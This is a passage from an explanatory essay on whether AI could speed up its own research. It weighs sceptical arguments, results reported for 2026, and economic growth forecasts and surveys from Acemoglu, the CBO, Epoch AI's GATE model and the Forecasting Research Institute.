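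Patel's answer on data draws on a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially, which required expertise only in machine learning. If AI learns to do machine learning research, it should therefore be able to improve the data too. This is a good answer for the early stage of training, when models learn from huge amounts of text, but it is less convincing for later stages, where companies may rely on private data written by specialists. It also leaves Wu's point about defining the score largely unanswered.

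Salvaggio's question counts more against the idea of a fully autonomous AI than against acceleration. The "self" could be a whole company, with people choosing the goals and AI doing nearly everything else. Research could then speed up a lot before those people became the bottleneck.

### Adoption and real-world feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier inventions, and they object to treating it as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

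Narayanan describes that pattern as a series of stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Some individuals start using them, perhaps to make simple apps, and eventually people change how they live and work. Progress at one stage does not guarantee progress at the next. In an example reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users were using its more capable "reasoning" models on a given day, even though they were available. Among paying users, it was less than 7 per cent.

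Real-world use also provides feedback that a laboratory cannot. A self-driving car has to encounter rare situations on the road before its makers can discover how it handles them, and they can't safely put many cars on the road until the cars handle most situations well. This learning takes years no matter how clever the engineers are.

The best reply is that AI research doesn't depend on public adoption. Anthropic's engineers can let AI write their code without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they work, and AI already writes most of it. So adoption could be slow almost everywhere while AI improved very quickly. Narayanan disagrees, and has said that he and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement, if it arrives, to be an exception to the usual patterns. Their view is most plausible for abilities that depend on outside feedback, such as medical care, because an AI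 can't learn much from treating patients until someone lets it treat them.

Narayanan took that position before the breakthroughs of 2026. He can answer that a mathematical proof is an advance in capability, whereas the theory is mainly about how long capability takes to change the world. He and his co-author are now turning the essay into a book. According to their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. The hardest thing for them to explain would be an AI company whose own AI had sped up its research severalfold, since that would be adoption as well as capability.

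### Erdil's slower path

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is a sceptic only by the standards of this debate. His median date for full automation is 2040. He told Patel in November 2026 that he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about the "software-only singularity", in which a software loop runs on fixed computing power and real-world data for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to justify more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance of it in the next three years, so he gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 only about a 20 per cent chance.

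Erdil had given his reasons at greater length in April 2025, when Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. At the time, Erdil did not expect AI to be able to do every remote job until about 2045.

Besiroglu argued partly from history. He estimated that AI had gained one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, about every three years, and that each had come with roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. He thought the world could afford only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase before data centres took up a sizeable share of the world's economic output. At the old rate, that would be enough for about one more major ability, and AI might need several, including the ability to stay coherent over very long tasks. However, nobody knows how to count "major abilities", and a slightly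 different list would give a very different date.

Erdil and Besiroglu argued that research needs computing power because it depends on experiments as well as ideas. Erdil compared this to an army with only 100 soldiers, which won't get very far even with excellent leadership.

Their most distinctive argument is that AI progress needs inputs from the whole economy. Besiroglu said that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and they all depended on one another. AI likewise gets its chips from a global supply chain and its training data from the internet, which took the world about 30 years to write. Many skills that people use at work have never been written down. Erdil thinks the most efficient way for AI to learn them may be to put it to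 work in many places and collect the resulting data.

If Erdil is right, a company could not reach superintelligence through work done only inside a data centre. AI would improve as the economy around it changed, though this could still happen quickly. Erdil thinks the case for a feedback loop is much stronger when chips and data collection are growing as well as software, and both he and Besiroglu eventually expect explosive economic growth.

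Kokotajlo replies that AI's need for so much data is a flaw that AI researchers can fix. People learn a new job from far less data than today's models need, so much better learning methods must be possible. He expects AI to find such methods fairly quickly once it has automated its own research. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), also thinks that a shortage of data would not stop an intelligence explosion. An AI that could learn a trade in a few weeks would not need decades of records from the whole economy. This reply is strong if software research can find those methods with the computers and data already available, but Erdil doubts that it can.

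Besiroglu's doubts about an explosion also depend on when he expects AGI to arrive. When Patel asked what would follow if it arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said the chance of a software-only singularity would then be "quite high", because computing power would not have had time to grow much and most of the progress must have come from software. So evidence that AGI is near should make people who share this view more worried about an explosion.

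### What the results of 2026 changed

Some of the evidence the sceptics asked for has begun to arrive. In 2025, Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish a newly released video game unlike anything it had seen in training. By November 2026, Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, within a year. In 2025, Erdil also doubted that AI was speeding up AI research by much. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, counts against that view. The finding is not conclusive, because Anthropic commissioned the report and METR published it less than two weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

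The strongest evidence against Chollet's essay comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. It is now very hard to argue that AI can add only a little to what human civilisation has achieved on its own. Chollet was still right that intelligence builds on culture, since Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics.

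This result does little to weaken Salvaggio's argument. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. It is easy to see that a proof is shorter, and a program can confirm that it still works, but researchers have no comparable way to check which question to ask next.

Thorstad and Erdil can also accept everything that happened in mathematics. Thorstad questions whether the growth will last, and one year of astonishing results is too short a period to settle that. The companies behind these results were also adding computing power all year, so the results don't show how far software would have advanced without it.

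## How economic forecasts leave the step out

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are modest, partly because they leave out the possibility that AI will help make better AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points. The forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become, but they also use different kinds of calculation. The calculations behind the lowest estimates have no way to represent AI improving AI, so they could not show an intelligence explosion whatever numbers went into them.

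Many of these forecasts are of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A bakery's TFP rises if the same bakers and ovens produce more loaves. Buying another oven may raise its output per baker without raising its TFP. Forecasts of labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, tend to be higher. When TFP rises, businesses usually invest more, and the extra equipment raises labour productivity further. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume that a 1 per cent gain in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by about 1.5 per cent.

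### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the lowest of the 14 estimates. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, first circulated the paper in 2024, and several later forecasters used his method.

The method relies on Hulten's theorem. When one small part of the economy becomes more efficient, the gain for the whole economy is the improvement multiplied by that part's share of the economy. If haircuts make up 1 per cent of the economy and become 10 per cent cheaper to provide, total productivity rises by 0.1 per cent. Acemoglu applies this to the tasks that AI can do.

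1. About 20 per cent of the tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help substantially. This figure comes from a 2023 study.
2. Businesses will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. That makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of each of those tasks by 27 per cent on average.
4. Labour is about 57 per cent of total costs, so the full cost of each task falls by about 15.4 per cent.
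5. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15.4 per cent gives 0.71 per cent more TFP after ten years, or about 0.07 points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and much of the remaining work depends on context that would be harder for AI to learn. Allowing for this, he estimates a ten-year gain of less than 0.53 per cent.

Each of these inputs is disputable, and because the formula multiplies them, moderate disagreements about each can produce a very different total. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The 23 per cent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, AI that interprets images, so it is weak evidence of what language models can do profitably. The inputs also describe AI as it was in 2023 and 2024,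 before it could do most of the things that now worry or excite people.

### What happens at 100 per cent

The table shows the results of Acemoglu's formula as the inputs rise, with the labour share kept at 57 per cent.

| Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years | Added growth per year | Added growth after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.71% | 0.07 points | 0 |
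| 100% | 23% | 27% | 3.5% | 0.35 points | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 27% | 15.4% | 1.4 points | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 4.6 points | 0 |

Even if AI helps with every task in the economy, the gain is about 15 per cent. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year grows by nearly 3.5 per cent a year for ten years, then returns to 2 per cent and stays 15 per cent larger than it would have been. The last row goes beyond what Hulten's theorem can support, because the theorem is an approximation for small changes and free labour would be a large one.

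**The gain happens only once because the formula compares the economy before and after some tasks become cheaper.** It has no equation for how AI gets better. AI research is one of the tasks, but the formula counts only its cost. Suppose AI research makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and AI does all of it for nothing. The formula then gives a TFP gain of 0.1 per cent, which is the money saved on researchers and their equipment. It leaves out the better AI that the research would produce.

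Adding recursive self-improvement would not be enough to fix this. If AI improved itself explosively, it might be able to do every task within two years instead of ten, but the economy would get the same 15 per cent sooner. For growth to stay high, AI would also have to speed up invention across the economy, or replace labour so completely that output could grow as fast as people and machines could build more machines. Acemoglu acknowledges that the theorem applies "so long as" AI's effects come from cost savings and productivity improvements on individual tasks. His calculation is a reasonable estimate of the gains from cheaper tasks, but it cannot show whether AI will go on to build better AI.

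### Goldman Sachs, the OECD, the IMF and Penn Wharton

Other well-known forecasts also start from an estimate of which tasks AI can do. Their numbers are larger mainly because they assume that AI can do more tasks, or that it saves more on each one.

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs published their forecast in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. They went through more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could help with 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They left out outdoor and physical work. On these assumptions, AI could replace up to a quarter of current work and raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The ten years start only once businesses have widely adopted AI. In past productivity booms, businesses took about two decades from the original breakthrough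 to adopt the new technology widely.

Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added the links between industries. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, every business that buys legal advice benefits. But as AI makes some services cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on things AI has not made cheaper, such as haircuts, and these increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Their 2024 paper put the US gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. A 2025 update extended the method to all G7 countries and raised the top of the range.

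Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied Acemoglu's method to Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applied a similar method to the United States but extended the forecast to 2075.

| Forecast | What it measures | How it sets AI's ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | US labour productivity | Tasks up to difficulty 4 out of 7, with no robots | Just under 1.5 points a year for ten years after widespread adoption |
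| OECD (2025) | G7 labour productivity | Share of each sector's tasks that AI can improve | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the US and UK, up to 50% smaller in several other countries |
| IMF (2025) | European productivity | Acemoglu's inputs, with alternative scenarios | About 1% in total over five years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | US productivity and GDP | 23% of exposed tasks are profitable to automate, with cost savings rising from 25% to 40% | 1.5% in total by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

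The forecasters share many inputs and use related methods, so their half a dozen small estimates are not independent evidence that the effect will be small. The IMF and Penn Wharton forecasts also use the 23 per cent from the computer vision study. A European Central Bank paper used Acemoglu's framework and had the language model GPT-4 rate 16,937 tasks. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed a boost of 1.5 points a year because Goldman Sachs and others had arrived at similar figures.

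Penn Wharton's forecast covers fifty years, and it shows that a longer horizon makes surprisingly little difference to this kind of calculation, although economists often defend small estimates by pointing out that ten years is a short time. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. Between 2055 and 2075, AI adds less than one per cent to the economy in total. The forecast assumes that AI saves more on each task over time, but the forecasters chose the pace of that improvement in advance, so the results would be the same whether or not AI could improve itself during those fifty years.

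### What official forecasters assume

Government forecasters have started to include AI, but only as a small addition to ordinary growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) provides the economic forecasts the US Congress uses for its budgets. In December 2024, CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* described how AI might affect growth, jobs and the budget, and said the size and timing of the budget effects were uncertain. CBO first put an AI adjustment into its main forecast in February 2026, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

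Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, report that CBO adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector for AI over the coming decade, and has published no figure for later years. The sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on total output after ten years is about 0.75 per cent, close to Acemoglu's estimate.

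CBO (2026) expects faster productivity growth from generative AI to offset some of the drag from an ageing population, leaving overall growth almost unchanged. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the US economy will grow by an average of 1.8 per cent a year after inflation from 2027 to 2036. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* reports the Trump administration's more optimistic forecast of 3.0 per cent. Growth at that rate would make for a very good decade, but it would be far from explosive.

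CBO also estimates about a two-thirds chance that growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation near 2 per cent, the top of that range is roughly 3 per cent in real terms. Explosive growth would fall in the remaining third, along with deep recessions and ordinary booms, and CBO does not say how much of that third it assigns to AI.

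Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square, a news service, that he would include a bigger boost than 0.1 points if he were writing a forecast now, though he added "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. With Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, he estimated how AI might affect the federal budget in four scenarios. AI adds 0.5 points a year to TFP growth, on top of what CBO assumes, in three of them and 1 point in the fourth. An extra half a point a year would make the economy about 5 per cent larger after ten years and 16 per cent larger after thirty.

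In the fourth scenario, which is meant to be dramatic, workers lose their jobs permanently and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital, but TFP still grows by only about 2.1 per cent a year. Dynan and colleagues also list some possibilities they chose not to explore, but AI that speeds up AI research is not among them. The possibilities they list are that AI might have little effect, that it might help lower earners most, or that people might take their gains as leisure.

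Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), likewise publishes a central forecast and uses scenarios to show how outcomes could differ from it. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) stresses how little confidence to place in the central forecast. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), also from the OBR, discusses how AI might change labour's share of national income, and therefore tax receipts.

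These forecasters have reasons to be careful about the near future. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, found that most businesses were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appeared to be small so far. US labour productivity growth has nearly doubled, from 1.3 per cent a year before the pandemic to 2.4 per cent since 2022, but CSIS argues that AI explains this less well than companies keeping too many workers during the pandemic and since letting their numbers fall. The industries most exposed to AI did not show the biggest gains. Over the four quarters to early 2026, a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that adjusts for how hard businesses work their staff and equipment grew by only 0.07 per cent.

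That is good evidence that an AI productivity boom hasn't already happened, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could build better AI. A feedback loop would start inside a few companies, and it might barely show up in national statistics until other businesses started using what those companies had made. METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed could be exactly right without contradicting the Federal Reserve paper.

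### Why the step is missing

Few forecasters explain why they leave out AI that improves AI. Those who do mostly cite the limits of their methods and hardly ever discuss how likely the step is.

The IMF economists come closest to a direct explanation. According to Cunningham, they forecast five years ahead, rather than ten as Acemoglu does, because the method does not capture AI's long-term, transformational effects. Penn Wharton warns that its analysis leaves out new products and quality improvements. This is a large omission if AI becomes very capable, because new medicines and materials would probably matter more than making today's paperwork cheaper.

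CBO has a different reason. CBO (2026) says it develops its projections to fall "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law". A forecaster who follows this rule can take an intelligence explosion seriously and still leave it out. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the economy grows by 1.8 per cent a year for the next ten years, and a 10 per cent chance that it grows by 20 per cent a year. The middle outcome is an economy about 20 per cent larger, while the probability-weighted average is about 70 per cent larger. A forecast of the middle outcome would be the same if there were no chance of 20 per cent growth.

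This is a sensible way to write a budget, since Congress should not spend money that will probably never arrive, but a bad way to prepare for an unlikely event with enormous consequences. CBO's 1.8 per cent was not designed to be evidence that nothing dramatic will happen, and people who cite it that way are misusing it.

Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios because doing so seems to them "exceedingly difficult". They chose scenarios that had attracted attention from scholars and the public in recent months. This criterion does not explain why they left out the intelligence explosion, which has also attracted plenty of attention.

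Other reasons for leaving the step out can be seen in the forecasters' calculations, although the forecasters do not present them as reasons. The most important is probably that they measured AI's ability at one moment. Goldman Sachs stopped at level 4 of 7 because that was its judgement in 2023, and the European Central Bank paper relied on ratings by GPT-4. This gives each forecast a fixed list of tasks that AI can do, which AI research cannot lengthen, and the remaining question is how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

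Growth models have a similar feature. CBO (2025) uses a model of the kind that the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, which calculates output from labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). In Solow's model, the forecaster supplies the rate of TFP growth. CBO can raise that rate by 0.1 percentage points or by 10, but the model has no mechanism by which better AI speeds up research.

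Relying on history also lowers the estimates. Goldman Sachs compared its result with the productivity gains that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Aghion and Bunel got 1.3 points a year by assuming that AI would match the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points by assuming that it would match the digital boom in the United States around the turn of the century. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Dynan and colleagues draw on research by Charles Jones showing that US output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, through one major new technology after another.

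The historical record is the strongest argument for expecting AI's effect to be modest. People living through electrification might reasonably have expected growth to take off, and they would have been wrong. But electric motors could not do the research that produced better electric motors. If AI can do AI research, the comparison omits the feature that might make AI different; if it can't, the comparison is probably about right. The record therefore can't settle how large AI's effect will be without a separate judgement about what AI will be able to do.

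Leaving the step out because a forecast covers only ten years relies on the same judgement. CBO's current forecast runs to 2036, and several of the forecasters discussed earlier expect AI to automate AI research well before then. The ten-year horizon is a reason to omit the step only if the forecaster thinks the step, or its effect on the economy, will come after the forecast ends.

Political caution may also play a part. CSIS calculates from CBO's figures that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth reduces federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, so CBO's small AI adjustment already lowers projected deficits by roughly that amount. If CBO forecast a boom that never came, politicians would have spent the expected gains. Officials could understandably wait for firm evidence, though CBO does not give this as its reason.

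Some economists surely omit the step because they think it improbable. Acemoglu has called the likely gains disappointing compared with what people in the industry promise. But none of these forecasts gives a probability that AI will build much better AI, so the omission alone doesn't show that a forecaster thinks it unlikely. Surveys of economists, such as one by the Forecasting Research Institute, are better evidence of what they believe.

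### Models that allow for much more capable AI

A few economists have built models in which AI can transform growth. Not all of these models include AI improving AI, though the size of their results makes it easy to assume they do.

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek took a first step in this direction in 2023. They supposed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, and that such workers account for about 60 per cent of the economy. Multiplying these figures, much as Acemoglu's method would, gives a one-time gain of 18 per cent. But they also argued that scientists and engineers are cognitive workers, so AI should speed up invention. They therefore added one percentage point a year to normal productivity growth of 1.5 per cent. After 20 years output nearly doubles, because growth of 2.5 per cent a year multiplies it by 1.64 and the one-time gain by a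 further 1.18.

The growth rate rises permanently by one percentage point but does not keep rising. In the forecast, AI makes researchers better at inventing things, but they do not invent AI that makes them better still.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) went much further in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank all tasks by complexity, measured by how much computation each requires. At any moment machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years, economic growth rises roughly tenfold to about 18 per cent a year, and wages fall by about 85 per cent. In a faster scenario, full automation takes five years. In a business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain too complex for machines and are left to people.

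The growth comes from removing the shortage of labour. Today a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone will not double its output, because it won't have enough people to run them. If machines can do every job, twice as many machines can produce twice as much, and the extra output can pay for more machines. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar's worth of machines produces 30 cents of output a year after wear and tear, and people reinvest 60 per cent of it. The stock of machines then grows by 18 per cent a year, and so does the economy. Korinek and Suh also assume that doing more of one task cannot fully make up for doing too little of another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back growth until machines can do nearly all of them.

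None of this requires AI to do AI research. Korinek and Suh's main result shows how AGI would affect growth if it were built, and it would hold equally well if human researchers did all the building. They choose how fast the level of complexity rises, so the arrival of AGI after 5 or 20 years is an assumption of the model, not evidence of when it will arrive. They also consider machines taking over the work that raises productivity generally, which is closer to Good's idea.

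GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to explain where the more capable AI comes from. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose doubts about a software-only explosion appeared in the previous section, are among its authors. Its main feedback loop works roughly as follows.

1. The world spends money on computing power.
2. More computing power and better algorithms produce AI that can do more tasks.
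3. Automating those tasks increases economic output.
4. Some of the extra output pays for still more computing power.

With the model's default settings, the world economy is growing by about 30 per cent a year by 2035, fast enough to double in a little over two and a half years. Recent growth has been about 3 per cent a year. Growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks, although a more cautious version of the model gives 12 per cent growth with 40 per cent of tasks automated.

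In GATE, AI helps produce better AI mainly by making the world rich enough to pay for it. That loop could run even if human researchers invented every new algorithm, and it is much slower than a software loop. GATE therefore gives little support to the idea that AI research would accelerate on fixed hardware.

It assumes moderate progress in algorithms, with the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halving every 9 to 16 months. That means algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues cite higher estimates, of threefold and sixfold a year.

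GATE's assumptions about investment are far bolder. It assumes a planner who directs the world's resources to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes. This planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Companies actually spent a small fraction of that, because they have to persuade investors who doubt that the returns will come, and because chip production is limited. This is a strong reason to expect growth to come later than in GATE, even if the rest of the model is right.

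Erdil does not treat GATE's output as his own forecast. He has said he does not expect US growth to average 30 per cent a year over the next ten years, both because he thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive and because the model might be wrong. Epoch AI describes GATE as a source of qualitative insights, not precise predictions.

The models of Korinek and Suh and of Epoch AI show that explosive growth doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Machines that could replace workers would be enough, if people kept building more of them. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement will stall therefore needs a separate argument that growth will stay near 2 per cent.

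## What economists, forecasters and AI researchers expect when asked

An economist who expects growth to stay near 2 per cent could believe that AI will not become very capable, or that even very capable AI would not change the economy much. Published forecasts rarely show which of these the forecaster believes. Cunningham, who compared the 14 estimates in the previous section, concluded in 2025 that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and less over how quickly businesses would adopt it or how easily its work could replace human work.

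If Cunningham is right, economists should raise their growth forecasts as they see AI improve. Otherwise, many would still forecast 3 per cent growth even if AI overtook people at almost everything.

Older surveys fit his view. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites one in which the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. That gap may have closed since. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked both groups what AI would be like in 2030, they gave almost the same answers.

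### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, set out to test Cunningham's conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

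Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios, then forecast the US economy in each. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not many people use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs | Household robots | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 |
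|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Good literature reviews, few new discoveries | AI can do about half of those that take a person a day | Can load a dishwasher in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories, with human assistants, quickly improve things like solar cells | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | Can load one in any US home, as fast as most people | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
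| Rapid | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months | AI is at least as good as every human | Can do the dishes and fix the plumbing anywhere in the world, faster than most people | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

Economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI, and AI experts gave 62 per cent. But when economists forecast economic growth without assuming any scenario, their median was 2.5 per cent a year. That is higher than most official forecasts, which are close to 2 per cent, but barely above the average for the previous five years.

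| Group | Growth 2025–29, all things considered | Growth 2025–29, rapid scenario | Growth 2045–49, all things considered | Growth 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative than those for 2025–29. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the earlier forecasts mostly cover the years before AI reaches that level. By 2045 businesses would have had 15 years to adopt it. Even so, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent.

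That would be a large change by ordinary standards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States last had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5 per cent in 1992–2001. The economy in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger than in the economists' all-things-considered forecast. The economists also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent by 2050 in the rapid scenario, with AI causing roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. Their 80 per cent range for growth was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent a year. But no group's median forecast came close to explosive growth.

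The economists' most common reason was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

The exact figures are uncertain, partly because only about 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Without that adjustment, the median for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario would be 4.0 per cent instead of 3.5. The survey page also displayed past growth prominently, which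 may have pulled the forecasts towards it. None of these problems seems large enough to hide a typical forecast of 20 or 30 per cent growth.

### What the economists disagree about

To find out why the economists' forecasts differed, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition. Variance is a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. They pooled all the growth rates that the economists considered possible, with their probabilities, and divided the total spread among four causes. For growth in 2025–29, the shares were:

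- **78.7 per cent** from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- **16.1 per cent** from economists disagreeing with one another about growth within a scenario
- **4.9 per cent** from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- **0.3 per cent** from economists disagreeing with one another about which scenario will happen.

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about the pace of AI progress. For 2045–49, the shares are 19.4 and 0.3 per cent. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong about the main source of disagreement.

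The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, so the 0.3 per cent is not a sign of consensus. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect fairly similar growth in each scenario. An economist might expect growth of 3.3 per cent with rapid progress and 2.4 per cent without it. Raising that economist's probability of rapid progress from 7 to 20 per cent, the range of the middle half of answers, would raise their growth forecast by only about 0.12 percentage points. By contrast, the middle half of the forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a gap of 1.6 points.

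The result is a weaker reply to Cunningham than it first appears. He compared published forecasts of extra growth that ranged from 0.07 to 30 points, made by people who assumed very different kinds of AI. Few of the economists surveyed expected growth near the top of that range, so the survey could not show much about why other people do.

Another problem is that two economists could assume the rapid scenario but picture different AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the effect was small because the economists' written reasons suggest that they read the scenarios in similar ways. That is a reasonable answer for the earlier period but a less convincing one for 2045–49, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. One economist might assume that progress then stops and another that it continues for 20 years. The decomposition would count this as a disagreement about the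 economy, although it is really about AI.

A separate panel that answered similar questions in February 2026 provides better evidence against Cunningham's explanation. Its members thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the original respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. So Cunningham's explanation fits the published models, while Karger's fits how economists respond when asked to assume very capable AI. Impressive new AI systems alone will probably not change most economists' growth forecasts. Economists would also need a reason to think the economy could absorb those systems quickly.

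### Whether "rapid" includes AI that builds better AI

In the full text of the rapid scenario, an AI agent writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and turns it into a film, while other agents run the publishing company and the film studio as well as highly competent chief executives would. AI researchers develop new energy storage materials and cancer treatments tailored to individual patients.

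**The scenario's text mentions neither AI improving AI nor superintelligence.** An AI with these abilities could probably do AI research too, since much of that research consists of writing software and running experiments. An economist might have assumed that AI would go on to improve itself after 2030. But Karger and colleagues did not ask anyone to assume this, and it is not among the main themes they found in the economists' reasons for their growth forecasts. The scenario also specifies how capable AI is at one date, but not how fast its abilities are improving.

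The 3.5 per cent figure is therefore a forecast of growth with AI that matches or beats the best people at most work, not of growth after an intelligence explosion. It isn't evidence that economists have rejected the idea of an explosion, because the survey can't show whether they thought one unlikely or never considered it.

The forecast still conflicts with the case for explosive growth, much of which does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18 per cent a year once machines can do every job. The rapid scenario comes close to describing such machines, but the median economist expects about a fifth of that growth under it. Most economists presumably think some tasks will remain scarce or something else will hold the economy back.

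### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

One small survey did ask directly about AI speeding up AI research. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

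This means tripling the exponential rate of growth. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, or a millionfold in total. To fit the same increase into two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

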